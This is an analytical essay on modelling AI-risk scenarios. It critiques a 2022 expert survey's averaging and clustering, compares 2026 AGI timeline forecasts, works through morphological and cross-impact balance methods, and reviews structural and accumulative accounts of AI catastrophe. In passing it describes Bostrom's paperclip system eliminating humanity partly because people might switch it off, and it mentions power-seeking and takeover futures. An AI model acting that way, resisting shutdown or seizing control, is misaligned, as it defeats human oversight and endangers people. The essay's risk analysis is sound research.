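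Averaging the ratings of each pair adds a separate problem. For AGI (0.51) and competitive takeoff (0.55), the result is 0.53. If these were probabilities, the chance of both happening could not exceed the chance of the less likely one:

max(0, 0.51 + 0.55 − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(0.51, 0.55), or 0.06 ≤ P(both) ≤ 0.51.

If AGI and a competitive takeoff were independent, the chance of both would be 0.51 × 0.55 = 0.28. The average of the two ratings is too high even if AGI always comes with a competitive takeoff. The same is true of any two unequal ratings, because the chance of both events can't exceed the smaller rating, and the average always does. Making a scenario more specific also doesn't lower the average. Fourteen conditions rated 0.54 still average 0.54, but fourteen independent events with that probability would all occur together about once in 5,600 cases.

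Another version of Kilian's call for participants, *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk Request for Participation*, which had 13 dimensions and 43 conditions, mentions conditional probabilities as a possible replacement for averaging. An analyst would ask how likely a competitive takeoff is if AGI arrives, then multiply the answer by the likelihood of AGI. If the answer were 40% and the likelihood of AGI about 0.5, the pair would have a likelihood of about 0.20. But respondents would have had to assess hundreds of pairs, and only 42 people completed even the short list of impacts.

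Averaging matters most for the claim that this is a complex-systems model. The researchers asked for independent judgements because they planned to evaluate interactions later. But the later step only averaged two numbers that respondents had given separately, which can't show an interaction. Suppose a fast takeoff is survivable under strong governance but disastrous in an arms race. A survey that asked about pairs could detect this. In this model, fast takeoff contributes the same impact score (0.88) in both cases, and only the score it is averaged with changes.

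The ratings do not support the researchers' claim that Emergence is less likely than the other three futures either. The four conditions in the table average 0.44 for Emergence and 0.38 for Balancing Act. Averaging all the conditions mentioned in the two narratives gives a similar result, about 0.54 against 0.48. The Emergence narrative also puts development in Asia at or below 50%, while the list of ratings gives 0.54 for Asia-Pacific. The differences are small and the scale is informal, so the survey does not seem to show which of the two futures is less likely.

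### What did the consistency check remove?

The paper kept 1,120 pairs of conditions, but its 46 conditions form only 981 pairs across dimensions. Counting the three superintelligence scenarios from the survey's appendix as a fifteenth dimension raises the total to 1,119. There is a strong case for some such addition. Even the 47 conditions the researchers cite form only 1,081 pairs, including pairs of competing conditions such as slow and fast takeoff, so a matrix that kept 1,120 distinct pairs must have had more than 47 entries.

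The 49 entries form 1,176 possible pairs, 57 of which join conditions in the same dimension. The check kept 1,120 pairs, so it removed 56. Either it removed 56 of the 57 same-dimension pairs and none across dimensions, or it removed some contradictory pairs across dimensions and kept about as many impossible same-dimension pairs, such as slow takeoff with fast takeoff. The first explanation is simpler and fits the paper's only example of a removed pair, a condition matched with itself.

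This is an inference from a total. In *AI Alternative Futures*, Kilian described a more thorough plan to go through the matrix cell by cell and rank how consistent each pair was. Perhaps he and his colleagues did so and used the result when they wrote the stories, without deleting anything. If so, they missed some problems, such as the "low-capability" agents with potentially superhuman abilities. There are stricter methods for finding such contradictions, and some also account for which conditions influence which.

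### Why Emergence happens outside the West

Clustering conditions by similar scores can show which ones respondents considered about equally dangerous and equally likely, but not that one leads to another. The setting of Emergence illustrates this limit.

Respondents gave advanced AI that first appears in the United States, Western Europe or their allies an impact of 0.20 and a likelihood of 0.78, the highest likelihood of any condition in the survey. They gave Asia-Pacific 0.66 and 0.54. Averaging each region's ratings with those for fast takeoff (0.88 and 0.45) gives an impact of 0.77 and a likelihood of 0.495 for Asia-Pacific, close to the other high-impact pairs, but 0.54 and 0.615 for the West. The Western figures are almost the same as those for competitive takeoff with multipolar diffusion (0.53 and 0.605), the two conditions at the core of Accelerating Change. Because the West's low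 impact rating offsets the high rating for fast takeoff, k-means is likely to group a Western intelligence explosion with gradual competition between companies.

Respondents were asked how much impact each region would have on society and security. Their answers don't provide a causal case for the setting, which would have to draw on facts about laboratories, computing power or politics to explain why an Asian programme is more likely to be secret, to find a large compute overhang, or to let a system redesign itself. Such a case might exist, but the survey didn't ask for it. The sample was heavily Western and included researchers in defence and intelligence. Their answers may reflect a considered view about which governments would use AI responsibly, or simple distrust of rivals.

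A defence planner who took the template at face value could make a serious mistake by concluding that sudden, uncontrolled AI is mainly a foreign problem. If anything, the respondents' ratings are evidence against this, since they rated the West as the most likely place for advanced AI of any kind.

Other details have the same origin. Embodiment (0.47 and 0.54) probably counts as a driver of Accelerating Change because its scores are close to those of the other middling conditions, such as moderate capability (0.47 and 0.62). The table also puts Accelerating Change and Shadow Intelligent Networks at practically the same point, although one is about corporate power and the other about runaway networks of agents, and a government would prepare for them differently. The clustering had to separate them on their remaining conditions, and the researchers supplied the other differences.

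### Correlations near 1

Correlations above 0.99 between whole dimensions are remarkably high for opinion data. People differ in how they use a scale. In this survey, the answers of respondents with basic knowledge of AI safety varied widely, while those of intermediate and expert respondents stayed closer to the average. Kilian and colleagues suggest that experience makes people more moderate. Someone who scores everything high will raise the averages of all 14 dimensions at once, and those averages will correlate even if that person sees no connection between the topics.

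Rating habits probably inflate the correlations but don't account for the most extreme ones, such as the 0.99. If each answer is the sum of a respondent's general tendency and a separate opinion about the condition, and both vary equally from person to person, answers to any two conditions correlate at 0.5. Averages over three conditions correlate at 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75, because averaging cancels some of the separate opinions. To reach 0.99, the general tendency would need 33 times the variance of the opinions, so each person would give nearly the same answer about every condition. A habit of scoring high also can't produce negative correlations, such as the −0.9 between accelerants and international governance.

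A small number of data points would explain both signs. If the coefficients are calculated from only three points, such as the averages of the three expertise groups, about 9% of unrelated pairs of normally distributed variables would have a correlation above 0.99 or below -0.99 by chance. That would be about eight of the 91 pairs of dimensions.

In the network of individual conditions, impact is rated higher than likelihood for all 16 conditions in the community around fast takeoff, and lower than likelihood for all 17 in the community around cooperation. These counts exclude the superintelligence entries, which have no published ratings. For the four conditions that connect the communities, such as goal alignment, the two ratings differ by at most 0.07.

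Such an exact split is more likely to come from calculating the correlations over impact and likelihood scores together than from two schools of thought among the respondents. Two conditions would then appear connected whenever people rated both as more severe than probable, or both as more probable than severe. On this reading, weak governance and a location in Africa or Latin America belong to the same community because each scores higher for impact than for likelihood. Checking the raw answers would settle this. Until then, the network is poor evidence that a change in one condition would affect another, which is what the researchers wanted to use it for.

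### The defence that this is exploration

Kilian and colleagues answer objections of this kind by saying that they aim only to outline the range of plausible futures, not to predict any particular path. They point out that past predictions about AI have a poor record and that expert judgement suffers from well-known biases. In *AI Alternative Futures*, Kilian told prospective respondents that scenario modelling concerns what could happen, not what will happen.

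This answers some of the criticism. A scenario can be useful without a probability, and a team that wants to test its plans against a secret, state-run project can use Emergence whether its likelihood was 0.44 or 0.54. The list of dimensions also remains useful, because it doesn't depend on the averages. But if the ratings are not meant to measure likelihood, they cannot justify calling one future somewhat unlikely and another among the more plausible, and planners with limited money will read such labels as advice about where to spend it.

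The four futures also limit exploration. Respondents gave an arms race a likelihood of 0.67 and power-seeking 0.65, both well above average, and the scenarios assign both to Emergence. Anyone who dismisses that future as improbable therefore also dismisses two of the dangers that respondents considered most likely. The four futures also leave out combinations that seem worth exploring, such as a fast takeoff under strong international governance, or a slow one in which misuse gradually weakens institutions. The full space of 15 million configurations contains both, but the clustering made them less likely to appear because it grouped conditions of similar severity.

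### The 2022 ratings in late 2026

Forecasts made in 2026 disagree on which future has the right timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI specialists and superforecasters, who are people with strong records of predicting world events. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates fall within the middle band, that of Accelerating Change and Shadow Intelligent Networks. The spread is also surprisingly close to the 28%, 44% and 28% obtained by rescaling the 2022 ratings, but the rescaling has little justification, so this may be a coincidence.

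Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect AGI much sooner, within the period of Emergence. In October 2025, the community's estimate for the question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* was June 2033. In March 2026 it was September 2032, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and in July it was October 2032, according to Metaculus's own list of questions.

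Different definitions of AGI explain part of the gap of nearly two decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's version has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. An announcement of AGI can come years before any system meets that standard. The 2022 survey only required a machine that could do most of a person's cognitive tasks, which is considerably easier, so the panel's date of 2050 is probably too late to compare directly with the survey's timelines.

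Some evidence also suggests that forecasters who expect slower progress have underestimated it. The same panel predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

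Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, changed their forecasts sharply in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. All of the forecasters now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, developers will probably build an AI researcher in 2027 that a company would rather keep than the best human team. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability somewhat below 50% and warns that others are overreacting.

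In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam rejects the trend that supports the early dates. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from OpenAI and Google on their own internal use show AI handling much shorter pieces of real work. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could do with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. His objection also weakens the case against the slower forecasters, at least where that case rests on METR's task lengths, because AI can beat a forecast about a benchmark without being able to do the job. It applies less to METR's estimate for Anthropic, which concerns the company's rate of progress, but that estimate is very uncertain and covers only one firm.

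The conditions are easier to judge than the dates. Low capability, where AI stays roughly as able as it was in 2022, had the lowest rating in its dimension (0.27) and has not come true, so the Balancing Act future needs a new premise. Respondents have also been right so far to favour the West, private companies and multipolar diffusion, since the argument about imminent breakthroughs depends on figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

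The speed of takeoff is still uncertain. Companies expect the pace of research to double and are competing to achieve this. That would be a large change, but far slower than a fast takeoff, which is defined as taking minutes, hours or days. It matches the moderate competitive condition, at least until an automated researcher exists and the pace can change again. A planner who adopts the earlier forecasts would therefore have to take the date from Emergence and nearly everything else from Accelerating Change. The clustering separated these two futures because respondents in 2022 rated an early arrival as high-impact but unlikely.

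## Testing whether a scenario is consistent

Average ratings can't show whether an early arrival of advanced AI is compatible with the gradual competition in the Accelerating Change scenario. Cross-impact balance analysis and general morphological analysis (GMA) with a full cross-consistency assessment can help with such questions, because both exclude futures by an explicit rule. Kilian and colleagues' check, which 1,120 pairs survived, was apparently not a GMA with a full cross-consistency assessment.

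### Ten futures for Earth's technosphere

In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) used GMA to outline what Earth's technosphere, the physical infrastructure of human society, might look like in 1,000 years. They wanted to guide the search for technology on other planets with a wider range of possibilities, because astronomers often assume that civilisations keep growing and consume ever more energy.

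Each possible future combines eight factors. Three are global: the economy (scarcity or abundance), political power (in the hands of one actor, a few, all or none) and society (hierarchical or distributed). These make 16 combinations. The other five describe technology: how far the technosphere overlaps with the biosphere (five values), how many centres the technosphere has in space (four), whether it evolves or follows a design (two), how autonomous its most advanced machines are (three) and how small its connected parts are (three). These make 360 combinations, so the eight factors together allow 5,760 futures.

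The researchers scored each pair of values for consistency from 0 (none) to 3 (high). Rule by one actor, for example, does not fit a distributed society. For the global factors, they kept pairs that scored 2 or 3, which removed 8 of the 20 pairs and left 3 of the 16 combinations. For technology, they kept only pairs that scored 3, which removed 50 of the 113 pairs and eliminated 97% of the combinations, leaving 11 of 360.

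The number of scenarios that remain depends on the cut-off, and the stricter one excludes pairs that are moderately consistent. Haqq-Misra and colleagues note that any reduction would make the later analysis easier. That is a good practical reason to exclude some futures, but those futures may still be possible.

The 3 global and 11 technology combinations form 33 complete futures. The researchers judged each future as a whole, asking whether the guiding "myth" of its society (such as "survival of the fittest") suited its technology, rather than scoring the links between the two groups pair by pair, which would have taken another 136 judgements. They kept 16 and merged those with similar technology, which left 10, or 0.17% of the original 5,760.

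Anthropic's language model Claude described each pair and gave arguments for and against its consistency, but people assigned the scores. Haqq-Misra and colleagues found that this saved a lot of time, but it produced some wrong assessments, which they corrected. Claude then drafted a description of each future for the researchers to revise.

| Future | Economy and power | Technology | What happens |
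|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | scarcity, one ruler | similar to today's | an autocrat rations resources in a closely monitored, urbanised world |
| Wild West | scarcity, a few rulers | similar to today's | competition for resources intensifies |
| Golden Age | abundance, rule by all | similar to today's | power is decentralised and vital resources are plentiful |
| Living with the Land | scarcity, a few rulers | simple tools | people return to subsistence living |
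| Transhumanism | abundance, rule by all | planetary engineering | people redesign the biosphere and make Mars habitable |
| Sword of Damocles | scarcity, a few rulers | planetary engineering | life depends on a fragile, finely tuned technosphere |
| Restoration | abundance, rule by all | part of the biosphere | after a collapse, simple technology helps nature recover |
| Ouroboros | scarcity, a few rulers | part of the biosphere | oligarchs take power after an AI catastrophe |
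| Deus Ex Machina | abundance, rule by all | leaves Earth | sentient AI expands across the solar system |
| Out of Eden | abundance, rule by all | separate from the biosphere | opponents of technology restore Earth while its supporters live in space |

Only one of the ten scenarios involves the rapid growth that could lead to interstellar expansion, so the method did widen the range. But none of the eight factors concerns an AI catastrophe. The researchers and Claude added the one in Ouroboros when they filled in the story, so no consistency score covers it. Haqq-Misra and colleagues accept that other people could write different worlds from the same inputs, and they don't consider this a weakness. It may not be one for their purpose, but a planner can't use the check to learn whether an AI catastrophe would bring oligarchs to power.

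### Cross-impact balances

In GMA, analysts judge whether two conditions can coexist. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes a method in which they judge how each condition affects the others. Cross-impact techniques date from 1968, and critics had objected that some of them fed expert opinions into overly elaborate calculations. Cross-impact balance analysis needs only addition and comparison.

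Descriptors in this method correspond to dimensions in GMA, and their states correspond to conditions. Experts score, usually from −3 to +3, how strongly each state of one descriptor promotes or hinders each state of another. They count only direct influences and score the two directions separately, because an arms race may weaken governance more than weak governance encourages an arms race. The scores form the cross-impact matrix, in which C<sub>ij</sub>(k, l) is the influence of state k of descriptor i on state l of descriptor j.

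A scenario z selects one state, z<sub>i</sub>, for every descriptor i. The support that state l of descriptor j receives in that scenario is the sum of the influences on it:

θ<sub>j</sub>(l) = Σ<sub>i</sub> C<sub>ij</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>, l).

The scenario is consistent if, for every descriptor j and every state l,

θ<sub>j</sub>(z<sub>j</sub>) ≥ θ<sub>j</sub>(l).

In a consistent scenario, every selected state must receive at least as much support from the rest of the scenario as any of its alternatives.

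Weimer-Jehle illustrates this with five acquaintances who influence each other's opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 243 combinations. Only two are consistent: either all five are indifferent, or Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both cases, although neither influences the other directly. The method can therefore reveal indirect effects that no expert entered.

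He also proves that multiplying all the scores that act on one descriptor by the same positive number leaves the consistent scenarios unchanged. Experts therefore don't have to agree on what a "3" means in absolute terms, as long as they consistently score the relative strengths of the influences on each descriptor.

### A worked example

The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic. They cover three of the AI model's dimensions, with two conditions each. Each row shows how one condition influences the conditions in the columns.

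| Influence of | Cooperation | Arms race | Weak governance | Strong governance | Multipolar | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | – | – | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Arms race | – | – | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Weak governance | −2 | +2 | – | – | +2 | −2 |
| Strong governance | +2 | −2 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| Multipolar | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | – | – |
| Centralised | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | – | – |

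The scores are based on assumptions, for instance that an arms race makes governments keep AI secret, which favours centralised diffusion (+1), and that weak governance lets the technology leak, which favours multipolar diffusion (+2).

Consider an arms race with weak governance and multipolar diffusion. Adding those three rows gives:

- arms race: 2 + 1 = +3, against −3 for cooperation
- weak governance: 2 + 1 = +3, against −3 for strong governance
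- multipolar: −1 + 2 = +1, against −1 for centralised.

Each condition has more support than its rival, so the configuration passes. If diffusion is centralised instead, the sums are:

- arms race: 2 − 1 = +1, against −1 for cooperation
- weak governance: 2 − 1 = +1, against −1 for strong governance
- centralised: 1 − 2 = −1, against +1 for multipolar.

This configuration fails because leaks through weak governance outweigh the secrecy of the arms race. Of the eight possible configurations, the only other one that passes combines cooperation, strong governance and multipolar diffusion.

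The configuration that fails has the same three conditions as the future that Kilian and colleagues call Emergence. GMA would probably keep it, since no two of its conditions contradict each other. With these scores, though, its other conditions would push diffusion away from the centralised condition. This result depends on the score for weak governance's effect on diffusion. If that score were zero, the centralised configuration would pass and the multipolar one would fail. An expert who believes in Emergence would therefore have to argue that secrecy has a stronger effect than leaks, and evidence about actual laboratories could support or weaken that claim.

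### Clashes between three conditions

Both methods rely on judgements about pairs of conditions, but some contradictions appear only when three conditions combine. Strong governance can coexist with an arms race, as it did when the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control treaties. It can also coexist with decentralised diffusion if governments trust each other enough to monitor the technology together. Rivals can also race while a technology spreads to almost anyone. But a future with all three would require governments to inspect nearly everyone's computers jointly while hiding their own work from each other. An analyst might reasonably exclude that future, but a table of pairs has nowhere to record that judgement. Judging complete futures, as Haqq-Misra and colleagues did in their last step, could catch the contradiction, but they had only 33 futures to judge, while the AI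 model has 15 million.

Cross-impact balances can catch this clash by summing the influences on governance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an arms race and decentralised diffusion each score −1 for strong governance and +1 for weak, while cooperation and centralised diffusion each score +2 for strong and −2 for weak. Strong governance outscores weak when a scenario includes either an arms race or decentralised diffusion (+1 against −1), but not when it includes both (−2 against +2).

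Adding scores fails when one factor reverses another's influence. Wide diffusion might favour strong governance in a cooperative world and weak governance in an arms race, while centralised diffusion might do the opposite. No set of scores for the two separate influences can represent this. Weimer-Jehle proves that every problem with a finite number of states has a matrix that represents it, but the matrix may need auxiliary descriptors for joint effects. An analyst has to notice a joint effect before adding a descriptor for it, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the method will find clashes nobody has thought of.

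### The order of events

A list of consistent scenarios also doesn't show how the world reaches any of them. Weimer-Jehle describes a search procedure, called succession, that starts from any scenario, replaces unsupported states with better-supported ones, and repeats this until nothing changes or the sequence loops. In the worked example, the same matrix and starting point can lead to opposite futures, depending on which dimension changes first. The starting scenario, an arms race with strong governance and multipolar diffusion, is inconsistent in all three dimensions. If the arms race gives way first, the result is cooperation under strong governance, which is consistent. If governance weakens first, the arms race continues, which is also consistent. If all three dimensions change at once, the procedure alternates endlessly between two inconsistent scenarios.

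The test also favours stable futures, which is a problem for studying catastrophic risk. A secret state project under weak governance might last only a year before its methods leaked, so the test would exclude it, but a year could be long enough for a disaster.

As one remedy, *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (Zhao, 2023) proposes making a separate matrix for each period and linking the consistent scenarios into a chain. Zhao concedes that such a chain may jump from an extremely good future in one period to an extremely bad one in the next, because each period's scenario is selected separately.

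*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) starts from sequences of events instead. An analyst lists the events that can occur, what each requires and changes, what the actors want, and which facts can't be true together. A program then searches every sequence up to a set length and rejects those in which an actor acts without a motive or an event is unconnected to the rest. It returns one scenario for each combination of final outcomes it can reach, so the set is diverse and does not favour familiar futures.

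The program checks consistency after every event. In an example based on the 1973 oil embargo, an embargo requires a united cartel. A united cartel can impose an embargo or split, but the program rejects a sequence in which the split follows the embargo, because a divided cartel would then be enforcing the embargo.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tested Polyscene against past events. They gave it the relations between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States on 1 January 2021, and allowed up to five events. Its scenarios put 5 of the 15 pairs of countries at war. Three of those pairs had fought by January 2026 (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten had. Five pairs drawn at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time.

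A much simpler method would have done nearly as well. The starting data classed seven pairs as hostile or tense, and all three wars came from those seven, so listing all seven would have produced four false alarms instead of two. The researchers also knew which wars had occurred when they built the test. Some of the scenarios are also odd. In the one that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support and then threatens Russia.

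In a second test, on shipping through the Suez Canal, Polyscene's scenarios included the diversion of container ships that began in December 2023, but with a blocked canal as the cause rather than attacks on ships. They missed the production stops at European car factories the following month, because reaching one would have taken more than five events. Polyscene also can't produce an event the analyst hasn't listed. For wars, the researchers could take their 65 event types from an established classification of news reports. AI catastrophe has no comparable record, so the list would depend on what its author could imagine.

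### Simulated expert panels

Cross-impact balances require many judgements. The AI model's 981 pairs of conditions would need 1,962 scores, two for each pair, one in each direction. Ross and Ross (2026) use a language model to make such judgements in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, which has not been peer-reviewed.

Their subject is Germany's energy transition up to 2050. One model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played five experts in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. It was instructed to have them argue, record dissent and then agree on each item. The simulated panel settled on 15 descriptors with three states each, which makes about 14.3 million configurations and 1,890 scores. It also gave every score a confidence level from 1 to 5.

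Ross and Ross then ran 10,000 simulations in five-year steps. Each run drew its scores at random around the panel's values, with a wider spread where confidence was low. They also applied random shocks to the matrix or to the support for particular states, to test which scenarios would survive errors and disturbances. Ten simulated stakeholders selected one pathway, and three more simulated experts converted it into numbers for energy models. The selected pathway reaches net-zero emissions, which is to be expected because the stakeholders were instructed to prefer such pathways.

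Ross and Ross warn that a consistent scenario may still not make sense as a story. They also acknowledge that their method looks for stable states and does not model abrupt breaks. They say less about whether five simulated experts add anything to one. Human panels are useful partly because their members make different mistakes. If five experts' errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

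σ²(1 + 4ρ)/5.

If the five experts' errors were independent, averaging their scores would reduce the variance of the error to a fifth of a single expert's. With a correlation of 0.8 between errors, 84% of the variance remains, so the panel is barely better than one expert. The 0.8 is an illustration, and Ross and Ross report no comparison with human experts that would help to estimate the real correlation. But the five experts share the same training and differ only in their instructions, so their errors are likely to be strongly correlated. Debate between them can bring out arguments that a single answer would omit, but their agreement is weak evidence that a score is right.

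The random shocks vary the scores around the panel's own values, so they can show whether a result is sensitive to small errors, but not whether all five experts have misjudged an influence in the same direction.

Human panels have faults too. Ross and Ross point out that dominant members can sway them and that their records rarely include dissent, whereas the simulated workshops left more than 250,000 words of transcript for critics to examine. They suggest that the workshops could use a different model for each expert. This might make the errors less alike, though probably not independent, because developers train their models on much of the same text. They also allow for people to step in at any stage, but nobody did in the German study. The technosphere researchers did check Claude's assessments, a far smaller task with 133 pairs, and found mistakes.

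## Structural and accumulative accounts of AI catastrophe

Consistency tests identify futures that can last, but a catastrophe may be a transitional state. Another group of accounts, most of them written since 2024, describes transitions in which a change in one part of society sets off changes in others until society as a whole can no longer recover.

### Kilian's structural risks

The 2022 survey model rated every condition numerically but couldn't represent one condition acting on another. Kilian's later framework, in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024, last revised May 2025), describes interactions but contains no ratings. Like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, he looks for causes that precede the faulty system or the attacker. He uses coal as a historical parallel, since the first railways and coal-fired power stations led through many steps to the vehicles that carried armies to the front in the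 Second World War, even though nobody had misused the power stations.

Kilian sorts structural risks by what comes first in the causal chain. An antecedent structural cause is an existing social arrangement that makes an AI hazard more likely. One example is software developers' custom of publishing their work. Anyone can strip the safety guardrails from an openly released model with basic fine-tuning (a little extra training), and the developer can't recall a dangerous version. If a state builds such a model into its defences without knowing it has a critical flaw, both that state and the countries whose networks connect to it depend on the developer's safety standards.

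In an antecedent AI system cause, the technology comes first and changes society. Kilian's example is a drug-discovery system that researchers deliberately repurposed to generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons in under six hours. His main concern is that such tools widen the range of people who could attempt an attack. The experiment supports this only for the design stage, since an attacker would still have to make and deliver the substance.

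The third category is the harmful feedback loop, such as the contest between the United States and China over chips. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the military, deepened American distrust. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. This created a black market and sped up China's own chip-making, which gives Washington more reason for concern.

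The chip example could equally well start with American policy, and Kilian concedes that his categories have a chicken-and-egg problem. He adapted the first two from Sam Clarke, who had already pointed out in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) that a category of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. The categories are therefore more useful for finding causes than for sorting risks.

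Kilian's levels rise in scale from individuals and companies through organised groups to states and the world. At each level he looks for three drivers: trust, power and incentives. For instance, people who distrust the news and have cheap AI tools may spread disinformation. Governments respond with AI-written messages of their own, and trust in all information falls further. He draws such chains as causal loop diagrams, in which a plus sign on an arrow means two things rise together and a minus sign means one falls as the other rises. A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing.

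A reinforcing loop can have a limited effect. If each trip around the loop returns half of the change that entered it, the effects die out after adding up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times the original disturbance. If each trip returns 110%, the disturbance grows until something else stops it. Kilian's diagram gives the signs of the effects but not their strengths, so we can't use it to distinguish loops that would cause a nuisance from those that would cause a catastrophe.

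### An index and a simulation

Kilian's proposed remedy starts with a structural risk index, modelled on the indices that governments and companies use to judge a country's political stability. It would have four parts with two variables each:

- diffusion: how fast AI improves and how widely it spreads
- integration: commercial and military
- policy: whether good rules are gaining or losing ground
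- dependence: of individuals and of organisations.

Analysts would put each variable on a common scale, such as 1 to 100, and calculate a total for a country or the world. The OECD and Stanford's AI Index already publish much of the data, but analysts would have to estimate military integration partly from press reports and expert judgement.

The total could mislead in the same way as the 2022 averages. If country A scores 90 for dependence on AI and 10 for weakness of its rules, while country B scores 50 for both, each averages 50. But if the danger comes from depending on AI without rules, the product of the two scores is a better guide, and it is 900 for A and 2,500 for B.

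Index values would then supply the starting conditions for an agent-based model, a simulation in which individuals, companies and states follow simple rules and affect one another. Researchers would run it hundreds or thousands of times under different rules, write up the results as scenarios and let policymakers play them through as war games. The simulation would produce the causal story, whereas in 2022 the researchers wrote it themselves around clusters of ratings. Kilian warns that a model with too many agents loses its usefulness, and he wants it to yield general principles rather than copy the world faithfully. He has so far published the design but no results.

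### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kilian's loops could do great harm without threatening civilisation. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, asks how such loops might lead to human extinction or irreversible collapse. Most earlier writers had imagined a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event caused by a superintelligent system. The best-known example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a system told to make paperclips eliminates humanity because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. The philosopher Toby Ord included decisiveness in his definition of an existential catastrophe.

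In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until a triggering event brings it down. Ordinary AI systems each damage only some parts of society, and society gradually loses its ability to correct mistakes. Kasirzadeh recommends central controls like those on nuclear weapons to guard against a single superintelligence, but for accumulating harms she recommends many separate monitoring bodies that share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

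Her levels are also levels of scale. People, institutions and AI systems make up the economic, political and military subsystems, which in turn make up the global system. A catastrophe passes through four stages: an initial perturbation, its spread through networks, compounding or cascading effects that amplify each other, and a shift of the whole system to a different state.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the stages with a scenario for 2040 called the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The perturbations first affect individuals. Criminals break into household devices such as smart fridges and mirrors and steal identities. AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person's beliefs. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI systems do much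 of the new work that people had hoped for.

These harms then spread to institutions. Hacked devices join networks that can attack power grids, and fabricated messages reach private conversations, where people used to trust what they read because they knew the sender. Firms have to run separate systems for an American and a Chinese bloc, and smaller countries must choose a side. When governments watch citizens more closely, people resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

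In the third stage, each problem makes another harder to solve. A universal basic income could support displaced workers, but companies resist the taxes that would fund it, and the richest 0.1% come to control over 70% of the world's wealth. Trading algorithms react to each other and make markets less stable. Distrust makes it harder for any government to organise a response.

The transition starts when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already weakened markets, riots follow, and earlier disinformation turns people against the authorities trying to restore order. AI failures in hospitals and communications add to the damage. With every government absorbed in its own crisis, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may not recover.

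The scenario is a poor test of the hypothesis it illustrates. Kasirzadeh claims that a modest disturbance can bring down a society that earlier harms have made fragile. But a simultaneous attack on three continents' electricity would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so a reader can't tell how much of the collapse the earlier damage caused. A stronger illustration would use a blackout that most countries would have survived in 2025.

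### The mathematics of a tipping point

Kasirzadeh mentions catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how gradual changes produce sudden ones, but leaves it aside as too technical for her purpose. The basic idea needs only one equation:

dx/dt = a + x − x³.

For illustration, let x measure how far society has broken down, so that it functions when x is near −1 and has collapsed when x is near +1. Let a be the accumulated stress. The left-hand side is how fast x changes, and society is at rest when it is zero.

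Without stress (a = 0), the resting points are −1, 0 and 1. The outer two are stable, but the slightest push at 0 sends the system toward one or the other. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, picture this kind of system as a ball in a landscape with two valleys and a hill between them. Stress makes the valley at −1 shallower.

Resting points satisfy a = x³ − x. For negative x, the right-hand side peaks at x = −1/√3 ≈ −0.577, where its slope, 3x² − 1, is zero. Its maximum is 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. If the stress a exceeds this value, there is no resting point on the functioning side, so x rises until it reaches the collapsed state at about 1.15. Society therefore changes little when stress rises from 0.37 to 0.38, but collapses when it rises from 0.38 to 0.39.

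Reversing the last step doesn't undo the collapse. If stress reaches 0.4, society collapses to x = 1.16. If a reform then cuts stress to 0.3, society has two stable states, one functioning (x = −0.79) and one collapsed (x = 1.13). Because it starts from 1.16, it settles into the collapsed state. That state disappears only if stress falls below −0.385, so even cutting stress to zero would not restore society.

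However, the jump can be slow. With a held at 0.4, x takes about 19 units of time to move from −1 to +1, and it stays near −0.577 for most of that time. A society in this position would look troubled but intact. If it reduced its stress to 0.3 before x passed −0.34, it would recover.

| Stress (a) | Functioning state (x) | Push needed to tip it | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
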